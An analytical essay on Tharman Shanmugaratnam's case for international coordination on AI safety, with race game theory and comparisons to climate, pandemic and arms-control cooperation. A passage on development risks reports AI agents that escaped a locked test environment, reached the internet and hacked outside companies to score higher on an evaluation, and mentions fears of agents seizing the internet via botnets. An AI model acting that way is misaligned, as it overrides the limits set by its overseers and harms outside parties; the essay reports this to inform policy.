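# Tharman Shanmugaratnam's case for international coordination on AI as a global commons problem

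## Tharman's roles, his AI speeches and the idea of a global commons

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, President of Singapore since September 2023, called governing artificial intelligence (AI) "probably the most complex collective action challenge we have" in his lecture *An Era of Possibility*. He gave it as the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the headquarters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on 15 October 2025. A collective action problem arises when parties acting in their own interests produce a result that is worse for all of them than cooperation would have been. Tharman argues that AI safety is such a problem, and that governments should therefore treat it as they treat climate change and global health.

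Most of the lecture was about the world economy. Tharman named three tasks: creating good jobs, steadying relations between the United States and China, and renewing multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states through common rules and institutions. He raised AI safety at the end, under multilateralism, after a long passage on reforming the World Trade Organization (WTO). He wanted guardrails, meaning limits intended to prevent the worst harms without regulating every use of the technology. He was concerned about scams and hacks more powerful than any so far, misinformation on a scale that could undermine democracy, bioweapons designed with AI, and autonomous warfare without agreed rules. He said that states will not be able to contain these risks on their own, and that it will be too late if they wait to see which ones materialise.

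In May 2024, at the opening gala of Asia Tech x Singapore, a yearly technology conference, Tharman (2024), in *Regulating AI*, named AI and climate change together as probably the most complex and important challenges facing the world. By the time of the IMF lecture, he ranked AI first, at least among collective action problems. He did not argue for the ranking. The closest he came to giving a reason in the lecture was his remark that experts predict a very wide spectrum of outcomes from unfettered AI development. That is a real difference from climate change, where negotiators at least agree on the quantity they have to reduce, but it is not enough to show that AI is the harder problem.

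### What the President of Singapore can decide

Tharman came to AI from economic policy. He was Singapore's finance minister from 2007 to 2015 and chaired its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, from 2011 to 2023. He also chaired the IMF's policy advisory committee and led or co-led international panels on financial governance, pandemics and water. Before he said much about AI in public, he had spent years trying to get governments to pay for things that benefit everyone.

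As President of Singapore, Tharman has prestige but very little power over policy. He won a direct election with about 70 per cent of the vote, but the prime minister runs the government. Singapore's Ministry of Law (2011), in a statement confirmed by the Attorney-General, said that the President's powers are custodial and that he can block government actions in specified areas but has "no role to advance his own policy agenda". The Istana's *President's Roles* lists the main areas as spending that draws on the nation's past reserves and key public service appointments. On most other matters he acts on the advice of the Cabinet. The Government of Singapore's *White Paper on the Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016) gives the head of state "no policy-making role". AI regulation lies outside the custodial areas, so Tharman cannot commit Singapore to an AI treaty or write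 rules for AI companies.

Shanmugam, as minister for foreign affairs and law, told the Institute of Policy Studies in Singapore that all of a President's public acts, including speeches, require the Cabinet's advice unless a power vested in the office allows otherwise. If he is right, the government has at least acquiesced to any speech a President gives on AI.

In November 2023, Parliament made a separate rule for international posts. Tharman already held four such posts when he became President. He chaired the trustees of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior figures from economic policy, finance and academia, and was a trustee of the World Economic Forum. He also co-chaired the Global Commission on the Economics of Water and the advisory board of the United Nations (UN) Human Development Report. These bodies want members who carry their official standing and still give independent views.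 A President serving in his official capacity could not do that. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and now prime minister, explained in *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong for the Second Reading Debate* (2023) that such a President would be "limited to representing the official Singapore position in everything he says".

The remedy was a new Article 22Q of the Constitution, set out in the Parliament of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment No. 3) Bill* (2023). The President may hold an office in a foreign or international organisation in his private capacity on three conditions: the constitutional bar on certain activities, such as active engagement in business, does not rule it out; the Cabinet advises that it serves the national interest; and the President agrees. While he holds the office, the Cabinet can advise him not to say or do something in that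 role, and he must comply. It can also require him to give up the office. Wong told Parliament that the Cabinet would generally advise the President not to comment on domestic politics, laws and policies, make commitments on Singapore's behalf, or keep any pay.

The phrase "private capacity" is therefore slightly misleading. Wong himself described the posts as core to the President's diplomatic role. The bill passed by 75 votes to eight, with all seven Workers' Party members voting against it, Mothership (2023) reported. Two days later, a notice in the Government Gazette recorded that Tharman held four offices under the new article, according to Connected to India's *Singapore President Tharman accepts four offices in private capacity* (2023). In August 2024 he took on another, as co-chair of a World Bank advisory council on jobs. MustShareNews' *President Tharman to co-chair World Bank jobs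 advisory council* noted that he also holds this post in an independent capacity and without pay.

Article 22Q covers an "office", and a speech on AI at a gala in Singapore or a single lecture at the IMF does not seem to be one. So the ordinary rule presumably applies, and he speaks as head of state. A World Bank panel on jobs is more closely tied to a post he holds privately. He does not announce Singapore's policy in either case.

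On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, addressed the UN General Assembly, and Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards and possibly a new international institution. The proposal is close in spirit to Tharman's position, but it belongs to the government and goes further than he had gone at Asia Tech x Singapore sixteen months earlier. There, in *Governing AI*, Tharman (2025) doubted that a whole new multilateral architecture would come very soon and emphasised "coalitions of the willing", groups that start making rules before all countries agree.

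The morning after that speech, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital development, repeated the President's coalition phrase and urged her audience to read the full text (Teo, 2025, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*). This shows that he has influence in government, but Teo and her colleagues retain authority over AI policy.

### Public goods, commons and free riders

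Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can keep out people who do not pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

A **public good** is open to everyone, and using it does not diminish it. A street lamp lights the pavement for people whether or not they pay their taxes, and one pedestrian's use leaves just as much light for others. A **common resource** is also hard to keep people out of, but using it depletes it. Any angler can fish in an open lake, and each fish caught leaves one fewer for the rest.

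A concert crowd can illustrate a **collective action problem**. When someone stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, until everyone is standing with no better view than before. A **free rider** benefits from what others provide without contributing, like a neighbour who drives on a shared lane every day but never pays towards its repair.

Suppose that *n* countries can each spend an amount *c* on a safeguard that gives every country, including the spender, a benefit *b*. A commons problem arises when *b* < *c* < *nb*, because the safeguard then costs the spender more than the spender gets back, but less than it is worth to the whole group. Take ten countries, a cost of 3 and a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If one stops paying, it gets 9 from the others' safeguards and spends nothing, so it does better by stopping. The same is true of every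 other country, but if they all stop, each ends up with zero.

The model understates the temptation to free ride on AI, because its free rider gains only by avoiding the burden of cooperating. When Tharman spoke of free riders in May 2025, he meant those who use other people's slowing down to get ahead, so they also gain a lead over their rivals.

AI itself is not a commons in the economist's sense, because people can use a model without depleting it. Each person's use takes up some computing time but does not wear the model out. A commercial model is more like a subscription film library, which economists call a club good, because its developer charges for access and can cut a customer off. A model that its developer has published for anyone to download is closer to a public good.

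Some of the problems Tharman sets beside AI do fit the strict definition of a commons. The atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon before the climate passes a given threshold, and every tonne one country emits leaves less room for others. Antibiotics are similar, because heavy use anywhere breeds resistance that spreads everywhere. Tharman mentions drug-resistant infections in the IMF lecture as one of the routes into global disorder.

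Tharman uses the word more loosely. In the lecture he refers twice to the "global commons", once alongside climate change and global health, and once as a general name for the largest problems that call for collective action. He then discusses two issues, AI and WTO reform, although the WTO has a membership list and so is not a commons in the stricter sense either. He never calls AI a commons, and the phrase "global commons" does not appear in his 2024 and 2025 Asia Tech x speeches. It does appear in the title of the G20 panel on pandemic preparedness that he co-chaired from 2021, "Financing the Global Commons". There and at the IMF, he uses it to mean a shared condition that no country can secure alone.

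Economists call safety from AI harms that cross borders a global public good, because one country's protection does not reduce another's and no country has to contribute to benefit. If a few governments stop someone from using AI to make a pathogen, every country is spared the epidemic, including those that did nothing.

The four harms on his list do not fit this description equally well. Engineered pathogens fit it best, followed closely by a war started by an autonomous weapon's error. Scams fit less well because, although the criminals may be abroad, a government can do a good deal through its own banks, telephone companies and police, and most of the benefit stays in the country. Misinformation fits in part. Much of it is domestic, but public trust is a little like the fish in the lake, because each convincing fake makes people slower to believe what is genuine, and the faker suffers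 almost none of that harm. The claim that states cannot cope alone is therefore much stronger for engineered pathogens than for scams.

The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Overfishing calls for a limit on the catch, whereas a public good that nobody wants to provide calls for contributions, which for AI would mean testing, monitoring, shared information and restraint by developers. Tharman's proposals are mostly of this second kind, and he has never called for rationing AI use. His loose use of "commons" therefore does little harm to his argument, provided that readers don't take it to mean that a resource is running out.

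### His main statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

Tharman's more recent remarks on AI have been about economies and jobs. In January 2026 the political commentator Ian Bremmer interviewed him in Davos. Tharman said Singapore will face the challenge of AI sooner than many countries because it is small, open and dependent on technology for its competitiveness, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026). In October 2026 he joined the heads of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok for a panel on "Small AI", which refers to modest applications in fields such as health care and farming. AsiaOne's *Don't fixate on one model* (2026) reports that he spoke about the fall in hiring of new graduates. He wanted governments to give firms incentives to hire them, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and to make such support a lasting part of policy.

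| Date | Occasion | Main point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | Asia Tech x Singapore, opening gala | AI and climate change are probably the world's most complex challenges, and AI needs international cooperation | Tharman, transcript |
| 27 May 2025 | Asia Tech x Singapore, opening gala | Neither markets nor geopolitical rivalry should decide how AI develops | Tharman, transcript |
| 15 October 2025 | Per Jacobsson Lecture, IMF | Governing AI is probably the most complex collective action challenge | Tharman, transcript |
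| January 2026 | Interview with Ian Bremmer, Davos | Singapore will meet AI's challenge earlier than many countries | The Straits Times, news report |
| 12 October 2026 | World Bank panel on "Small AI", Bangkok | Governments must act quickly on the decline in first jobs for graduates | AsiaOne, news report |

Tharman was also guest of honour at the Asia Tech x gala in May 2026. The organiser's press release, *ATxSummit 2026 Opens with Shared Regional Ambition to Harness AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes him presenting prizes to student teams from Brunei, Cambodia and Myanmar but records no remarks of his on AI. The sources for his case for coordination on safety are therefore the three transcripts from 2024 and 2025. He set out most of the reasoning about incentives in the May 2025 speech.

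## Why he says competition alone will not make AI safe

Tharman began his May 2025 speech at Asia Tech x Singapore by saying that AI is advancing much faster than people's understanding of it, including that of the scientists at the front of the field. This would matter less if societies could discover the harms by trial and error and then undo them, but he doubts that they can. He compares waiting for the results of the AI race with waiting to see what happens once the climate passes its tipping points.

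Tharman describes an "optimism gap" between people who expect widespread benefits from AI and people who expect profound risks. He thinks both groups are very likely right, because the benefits and the risks come from the same technology. Governments could stand back if only the optimists were right, or try to stop AI if only the pessimists were.

Tharman's last observation was that AI companies have an incentive to put speed ahead of safety. Seven or eight leading companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They believe that whoever gets there first will gain a great deal. Tharman does not accuse them of bad intentions. He said they try to improve their models, for instance by using human feedback to reduce false answers, but the models are also becoming larger and more complex.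 Rivalry between states also favors speed over safety, although having the most advanced system does not directly improve health care, learning or food supplies. He concluded that societies cannot abandon AI to "the jungle of the markets or geopolitics".

Tharman's argument rests mostly on incentives, and he states that part a little too broadly, because competition does produce some safety. A hospital will stop buying a diagnostic tool that harms its patients, and Tharman says that every developer of medical AI has an interest in preserving trust. Competition fails when the victims are not the customers. If a model helps someone engineer a pathogen, the people infected cannot pressure its developer by taking their business elsewhere.

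Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long hoped that companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still wants that race, but he now thinks companies must also slow the improvement of their models, and that this will take coordination across the industry and between governments.

### The three options

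The first option Tharman considers is leaving AI to competition, which he calls plainly irresponsible. He said governments do not let the leading fossil fuel companies dictate climate strategy, and should not let technology companies set the terms of the future.

The second is to slow AI innovation in general. Tharman does not think it would be a huge setback if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, took thirty years instead of twenty to arrive and spread through the economy. Governments could use the extra decade to agree on standards and norms. He called the idea tempting but "not realistic", because rules for AI have to fit very different sectors and regions, international consensus on that scale is extraordinarily hard to reach, and there will always be free riders.

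He rejects a slowdown because he thinks it is infeasible, not undesirable, so much of his objection would disappear if it became feasible. His point about sectors is weaker than his point about free riders, because a limit on how quickly a handful of companies may advance their largest models would not need separate versions for hospitals and banks. The difficulty of writing rules for every sector is at least as much a problem for the option he prefers.

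That third option is to encourage innovation and regulate the use of AI in the sectors where it can do the most good, while guarding separately against the worst harms. Health care is his main example. Singapore's guidelines require developers of medical AI to get feedback from clinicians and patients, and the European Union has gone further by legislating. The great advantage of working by sector is that a country can start alone. Its own patients receive most of the benefit of safer medical AI, so it has reason to act whatever other countries do.

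### What the 2024 speech adds

Tharman's idea of concentrating on the worst harms comes from his speech a year earlier, in which he borrowed Bismarck's remark about politics and called AI regulation "the art of the next best". The best outcome would be AI that does only good, but he thinks only a moratorium would avoid all risk of bad outcomes, and it would also give up the benefits in medicine and elsewhere. The next best is to get the most good out of AI, avoid the worst harms, and help people deal with the lesser ones. For example, workers who lose their jobs would need help finding new ones, and schools would have to teach children to deal with misinformation.

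He also argued that governance supports innovation, because without it people will stop trusting AI and innovation will eventually stall. This gives companies a selfish reason to accept rules, although each would still prefer its rivals to do the work of earning the public's trust.

His most important further argument for coordination is what he called mutual security. He worried that unsafe AI in weapons or state surveillance could "go rogue" and provoke responses that could end in catastrophe. On this argument, all countries, including the great powers, should want other countries' AI to be safe, even if they do not care about those countries' citizens.

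The harms he wants to avoid have changed from speech to speech:

- **May 2024:** large-scale displacement of middle-skilled workers, energy use that conflicts with climate goals, the breakdown of social trust, and rogue AI in weapons or surveillance.
- **May 2025:** the erosion of trust in democracy, and unintended escalation in war, where he wants humans to keep the decisions.
- **October 2025:** the list in his IMF lecture, which added engineered pathogens and more powerful scams and hacks.

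None of these lists includes a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use. He came closest to raising this risk in 2024, when he said the world cannot wait to find out whether superintelligence has arrived.

### A worked example

An example shows why mutual security matters so much. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Tharman, and higher numbers are better.

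| Choices | Payoffs with no shared loss | Payoffs with a shared loss of 2 if anyone is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 to the fast one, 1 to the careful one | 2 to the fast one, −1 to the careful one |
| Both fast | 2 each | 0 each |

With no shared loss, each developer does better by being fast. If the other is careful, being fast gets it 4 instead of 3. If the other is fast, being fast gets it 2 instead of 1. Both therefore choose to be fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

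Now suppose that fast development by either one brings an expected loss of 2 to both. Each developer then does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If the other is careful, being careful yields 3 rather than 2, and if the other is fast, being fast yields 0 rather than −1. It is therefore stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

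The larger the shared loss *L*, the less each developer needs to trust the other. Being careful always lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and it prevents the loss only if the other developer is careful too. If the chance of that is *p*, being careful is the better choice when *pL* > 1. With a loss of 2, each developer needs to think the other is more likely than not to be careful. With a loss of 10, any chance above one in ten is enough. If the loss is below 1, being careful is the worse choice even when the other developer is certain to be careful.

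The size of the shared loss is probably the best reason to think that an agreement on catastrophic harms could hold where a general slowdown would fail. A general slowdown would cover translation tools and shopping assistants, where being first is worth a lot and the shared loss is small. An agreement about pathogens or autonomous weapons covers only cases where the shared loss is large, and governments would have to give up much less. Tharman has since made a similar point about the United States and China. Cebu Daily News quotes him as saying that they could remain intense rivals, including in AI, while exercising restraint in other fields because it would be in their common interest.

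### Free riders and dangers in development

Free riding threatens his third option too. A country that stays out of an agreement on engineered pathogens still shares in the protection, and its companies avoid testing delays. Tharman responds that the leading companies "need rules and transparency so that they all play the game". He wants governments to be involved, and he wants common standards and benchmarks so that people can compare companies on safety.

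Inside one country this could work even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a fine of more than 1 on any developer that goes fast makes going carefully the better choice, whatever the other developer does. No authority can impose that fine on a rival state, so between states transparency has to work by raising *p*, which helps only if the shared loss is large enough.

The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that AI can cause damage before it is put to use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Rules about the use of AI in health care or finance would not have covered them, because they were not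 being used in either field. A benchmark for finished models might also have come too late, because the damage happened during testing.

Amodei bases his case for slowing down partly on this incident. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason is that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Today's models show the failures that researchers need to study. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

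Amodei proposes a much narrower slowdown than the one Tharman rejected. Tharman imagined an extra decade for AI in general. Amodei wants to slow the development of the most capable models without halting training, which need not delay the use of existing models in clinics or on farms. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's and who check training as well as finished models. They would extend the transparency Tharman wants to the training stage, which sector rules don't cover. Anthropic has committed to this step. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, followed by governments, including authoritarian ones where possible.

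*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further. It describes first building the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, then possibly halting frontier development until researchers are justifiably confident that it can safely resume.

Tharman's remark about the lack of consensus also fits the AI companies less well than it did in May 2025, though it still fits the White House. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. When Amodei published his essay in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with his assessment,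 but President Trump called such concerns exaggerated, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

His doubts about free riders have held up better. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in June 2026 for a temporary slowdown but expected verification to be harder than in traditional arms control. Amodei also says that coordinated pacing need not take away developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That may reassure Washington, but it gives everyone behind the leaders a reason to distrust the idea.

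### Models of AI races

Researchers disagree about which column of the table is closer to reality. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, racing could also provoke a preventive attack, make loss of control more likely, and concentrate enormous power in a few hands at home. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

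Katzke and Futerman agree with Tharman that control of AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and will spread throughout the economy. They favour a narrow agreement that would instead restrict development. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other states could see, so it would be easier to police than thousands of separate uses.

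In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that which game states are in depends on how large the harm from losing control is relative to the value of winning safely. They assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and that both pause if it is above about 8.9 times. Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. If the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up, as the free rider does in Tharman's argument.

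*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed over time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk the firms no longer both race. Faster safety research favours pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens when firms can hide their newest models until they deploy them. When risk is moderate, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can respond. This supports Tharman's case for transparency, but only if that transparency covers unreleased models. But as Roussel and colleagues note, earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make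 catastrophe more likely, because developers then skimp on safety. In their model, developers choose only once, so they cannot punish a rival who cheats. It may be safest to share a lot about safety practices and be more careful about revealing who is ahead.

None of these models can establish what the payoffs are. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at a trust dilemma after raising the value of mutual restraint in their table from 3 to 5. They give reasons for the change, but a sceptic could reject it and keep the original game. Katzke and Futerman give an example that counts against their own conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that puts national survival first would then build it.

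People also may not respond to payoffs as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where an unsafe move brought more money and 1.5 steps of progress instead of one, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. In exploratory analyses, they were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and when they were falling behind. The experiment does not test a shared catastrophe, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. But it suggests that telling rivals how large the danger is may be less effective than showing them that the other side has slowed down.

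Governments may also be wrong about what their rivals want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that speeds up because it thinks China is determined to race could lead China to start racing.

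## What climate, pandemics, water and arms control show about cooperation on AI

Race models depend on payoffs that nobody can observe, so it helps to look at how governments have responded to other shared dangers. Between 2017 and 2024, Tharman chaired or co-chaired international groups on finance, pandemics and water, and each told governments they were neglecting a problem none of them could solve alone.

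### What became of his three reports

In April 2017 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a forum of large economies, set up the Eminent Persons Group on Global Financial Governance with Tharman as chair. It finished its work in October 2018, according to Peters (2019), in *Making the Global Financial System Work for All*. The group found that development banks, aid agencies and private investors worked separately and to different standards. Its *Key Thrusts* put the world's annual shortfall on infrastructure alone at well over US$1 trillion.

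The group's main proposal was the country platform, an arrangement run by the borrowing government in which all its lenders work to the same core standards. The group feared that without enough transparency, lenders would compete by offering subsidies or lowering their standards. It also wanted development banks to pool their risks, so that pension funds and insurers could buy into a large, diversified set of projects. Governments took up the smaller parts of these proposals. In 2021, South Africa and a group of donors agreed on a partnership similar to a country platform to move the country away from coal, and the G20 commissioned a review of how much capital development banks need. Pooling risks across the whole system of development banks has moved much more slowly.

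In January 2021, the G20 asked a High Level Independent Panel, co-chaired by Tharman, how to pay for protection against the next pandemic. *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) found that governments had dangerously underfunded global public goods such as disease surveillance, and that nobody was accountable for the gaps. The panel called for at least US$15 billion a year in new international money for five years. Two-thirds would go to a Global Health Threats Fund, with each country's share of contributions agreed in advance. A board of health and finance ministers would oversee the system. It would be loosely modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis.

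The panel estimated that a major pandemic costs government budgets about 700 times that yearly sum. By that estimate, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 700, or about 0.14 percentage points, even without counting the deaths prevented.

Governments built the institutions but did not require countries to pay for them. They set up a Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, and a G20 task force that brings finance and health ministries together, according to the P4H Network's *Closing the deal*. But contributions to the fund are voluntary, and it started with about US$2 billion in total, while the panel wanted US$10 billion a year. Four years after the first report, South Africa's G20 presidency reconvened the panel, which found the world still "dangerously underprepared", according to the National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent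 Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20*. The Joep Lange Institute, a global health institute whose adviser sat on the panel, adds that funding is shrinking as the threats grow.

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States, which had begun to leave the WHO, took no part. The hardest question was what countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen should get in return, such as access to the resulting vaccines. Negotiators left that question to a later annex, and countries could not sign the agreement until the annex was ready.

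The Global Commission on the Economics of Water argued in its final report, published in October 2024, that governments manage water as if it were purely local. Much rain begins as moisture released by forests and soils, often in another country, so clearing a forest can dry out farmland far downwind. The commission warned that the water crisis could put more than half the world's food production at risk by 2050. It wanted countries to treat the water cycle as a global common good under a Global Water Pact, and to redirect some of the more than US$700 billion they spend each year on water and farm subsidies. The pact had no treaty text, and the next UN water conference was then more than two years away.

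Tharman does not compare AI with water in his main speeches on AI. The comparison would be discouraging. A downwind country suffers when its neighbour fells a forest, but it has little to offer the neighbour in return for stopping. Most countries are in much the same position with respect to the few that develop the most capable AI.

### Climate and the "long challenges"

Climate is the comparison Tharman makes most often. He developed it furthest in November 2024, in the first JY Pillay Lecture, part of a series on governance in Singapore. In *How we can tackle the world's three 'long challenges'*, Tharman (2024) grouped climate change and AI with ageing societies. He argued that in all three, today's decisions will determine how well the next generations live, and short-sighted politics gets in the way.

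In the lecture, he also made his plainest statement about loss of control, speaking of AI systems "moving beyond our control" as AI comes to write most AI programs. The lists of harms in his Asia Tech x and IMF speeches do not include this risk.

Tharman was more modest about remedies for AI than for climate. He wanted climate policy to centre on carbon pricing, backed by regulation of particular sectors and public investment in research and power grids. He expected AI regulators to keep lagging behind the technology and said societies should assume that "there will be some bad". He would deal with lost jobs mostly outside AI policy, with training, wage subsidies and redistribution through taxes.

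Tharman describes two difficulties in climate policy that also apply to AI, although he does not make the connection himself. The first is carbon leakage, which occurs when polluting companies move to countries with looser rules. An AI developer can probably move more easily than a steelworks. The second is that governments struggle to compare their efforts. Europe combines carbon prices, regulation and subsidies, China has only limited pricing, and the United States has avoided pricing altogether. Negotiators can at least try to convert these policies into an effective price per tonne. AI safety rules differ just as much, but there is no common unit of risk for comparing them. Tharman was asking for a conversion of this kind when he told his IMF audience that the United States and China share an interest in "common or equivalent oversight standards" for AI in health care and transport.

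The word "long" fits AI less well. Tharman told his Singapore audience that the largest benefits of climate action come decades later. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies less than two years after he gave the lecture. A shorter horizon should make it easier to persuade voters to accept restraint, because they would live to see the benefit, but it leaves diplomats much less time. Global emissions kept rising for decades after governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992.

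### Why it matters who stays out

Climate is also an easier problem in one respect, because a tonne of carbon saved anywhere helps by the same amount. Other kinds of safety depend on countries' efforts in different ways, and in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases. For emissions, shared safety depends on the total of all countries' efforts. For the control of an infectious disease, it depends on something closer to the smallest effort, because an outbreak can spread from wherever surveillance is worst. For a vaccine, it depends on the largest effort, since one laboratory's success can protect everyone.

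If nine countries each make an effort of 1 and a tenth does nothing, safety is 9 out of a possible 10 when it depends on the total effort. It is zero when it depends on the weakest effort. When it depends on the best effort, the world loses nothing unless the tenth country was the only one able to do the work.

| Harm Tharman names | How countries mostly produce safety | What happens if one stays out |
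|---|---|---|
| Pathogens designed with AI | Weakest participant, for safeguards on models; best effort, for vaccines | One capable model without safeguards can undo the others' care |
| AI-powered scams and hacks | Sum, for policing; best effort, for finding and fixing software flaws | Criminals gain a refuge, but policing elsewhere still helps |
| Runaway misinformation | Sum | Other countries lose a little protection |
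| Autonomous warfare | Weakest participant among well-armed states | Very serious if the absentee is a major power, minor if it has no such weapons |
| AI beyond human control | Weakest participant among the leading developers | One careless developer may be enough |

Incentives to cooperate can be better when everyone's safety depends on the weakest participant than they are in climate policy. In the earlier example, ten countries each pay 3 for a safeguard. Suppose full protection is worth 10 to each. When efforts add up, as in climate policy, a country that stops paying loses 1 and saves 3. When safety depends on the weakest participant, it loses 10 and saves 3, so it keeps paying as long as it trusts the others to pay. If one country cannot afford its share, the other nine can cover it for an extra third of a unit each, far less than the 10 each would otherwise lose.

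That is the self-interested case for helping poorer countries detect diseases, which the pandemic panel also made. Smallpox eradication is the best example. The Soviet Union and the United States both backed the campaign during the Cold War, and it finished in places that needed help and mostly accepted it. At the frontier of AI, the weakest participant is likely to be a rich company or a great power that expects to gain by being less careful. Other countries cannot fix that by paying for its safeguards, so they would have to change what it gains by racing or persuade it that the shared loss is large.

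Tharman (2026), in *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder*, an interview in Davos, said that most of the world's problems need only "a solid core of countries" with enough of the world's trade, carbon emissions, expertise and innovation. This approach suits problems where each member's efforts add to the result. For example, a coalition with two-thirds of the world's telephone companies could do a lot about scams. But if the same share of the developers able to build a dangerous biological model joined a coalition, it might achieve very little, because the rest could still build one.

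But only a few countries may have to join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between those two would cover most frontier development. This concentration helps only while a capability stays at the frontier, because once a developer publishes a model for download, the weakest participant could be anyone with a copy.

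A coalition without the great powers can do most on problems where the outcome depends on the single most successful effort. If a group of smaller countries pays for a better way to test models, or finds a flaw in widely used software, others can use the result whether or not they joined. Covid-19 vaccines showed the limit of this. Laboratories in a few countries developed them quickly, but much of the world still waited for doses.

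### Warheads and algorithms

In Davos, Tharman said that governing AI differs from nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI, it advances faster than states can comprehend, and algorithms and their effects are much harder to count than warheads.

Private ownership is probably the least serious of these. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants. Governments made private manufacturers phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

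The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on strategic weapons. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a treaty that named a particular model or test could be out of date before it took effect. Negotiators can partly get around this by agreeing on the aim and letting a technical body revise the limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their schedules for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals several times without negotiating a new treaty.

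The strongest lesson from arms control is that a treaty should limit things that other countries can count. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after ratifying it. An AI treaty that relied on promises about software would invite similar cheating. Governments could instead count chips and large data centres to estimate who can train the most capable models. These counts would not measure what a model can do, and better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same hardware.

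Tharman concluded that some cooperation is still possible if governments are realistic and guard "only against the worst". His clearest example is keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. At the IMF he cited a commission set up by the Netherlands that had recommended legally binding restrictions, and he noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had already said they agreed with the principle. Outsiders could hardly verify compliance with such a rule, because it concerns software inside a state's most secret systems. The rule might hold anyway, because a government that gave an unreliable machine control of its arsenal would endanger itself first.

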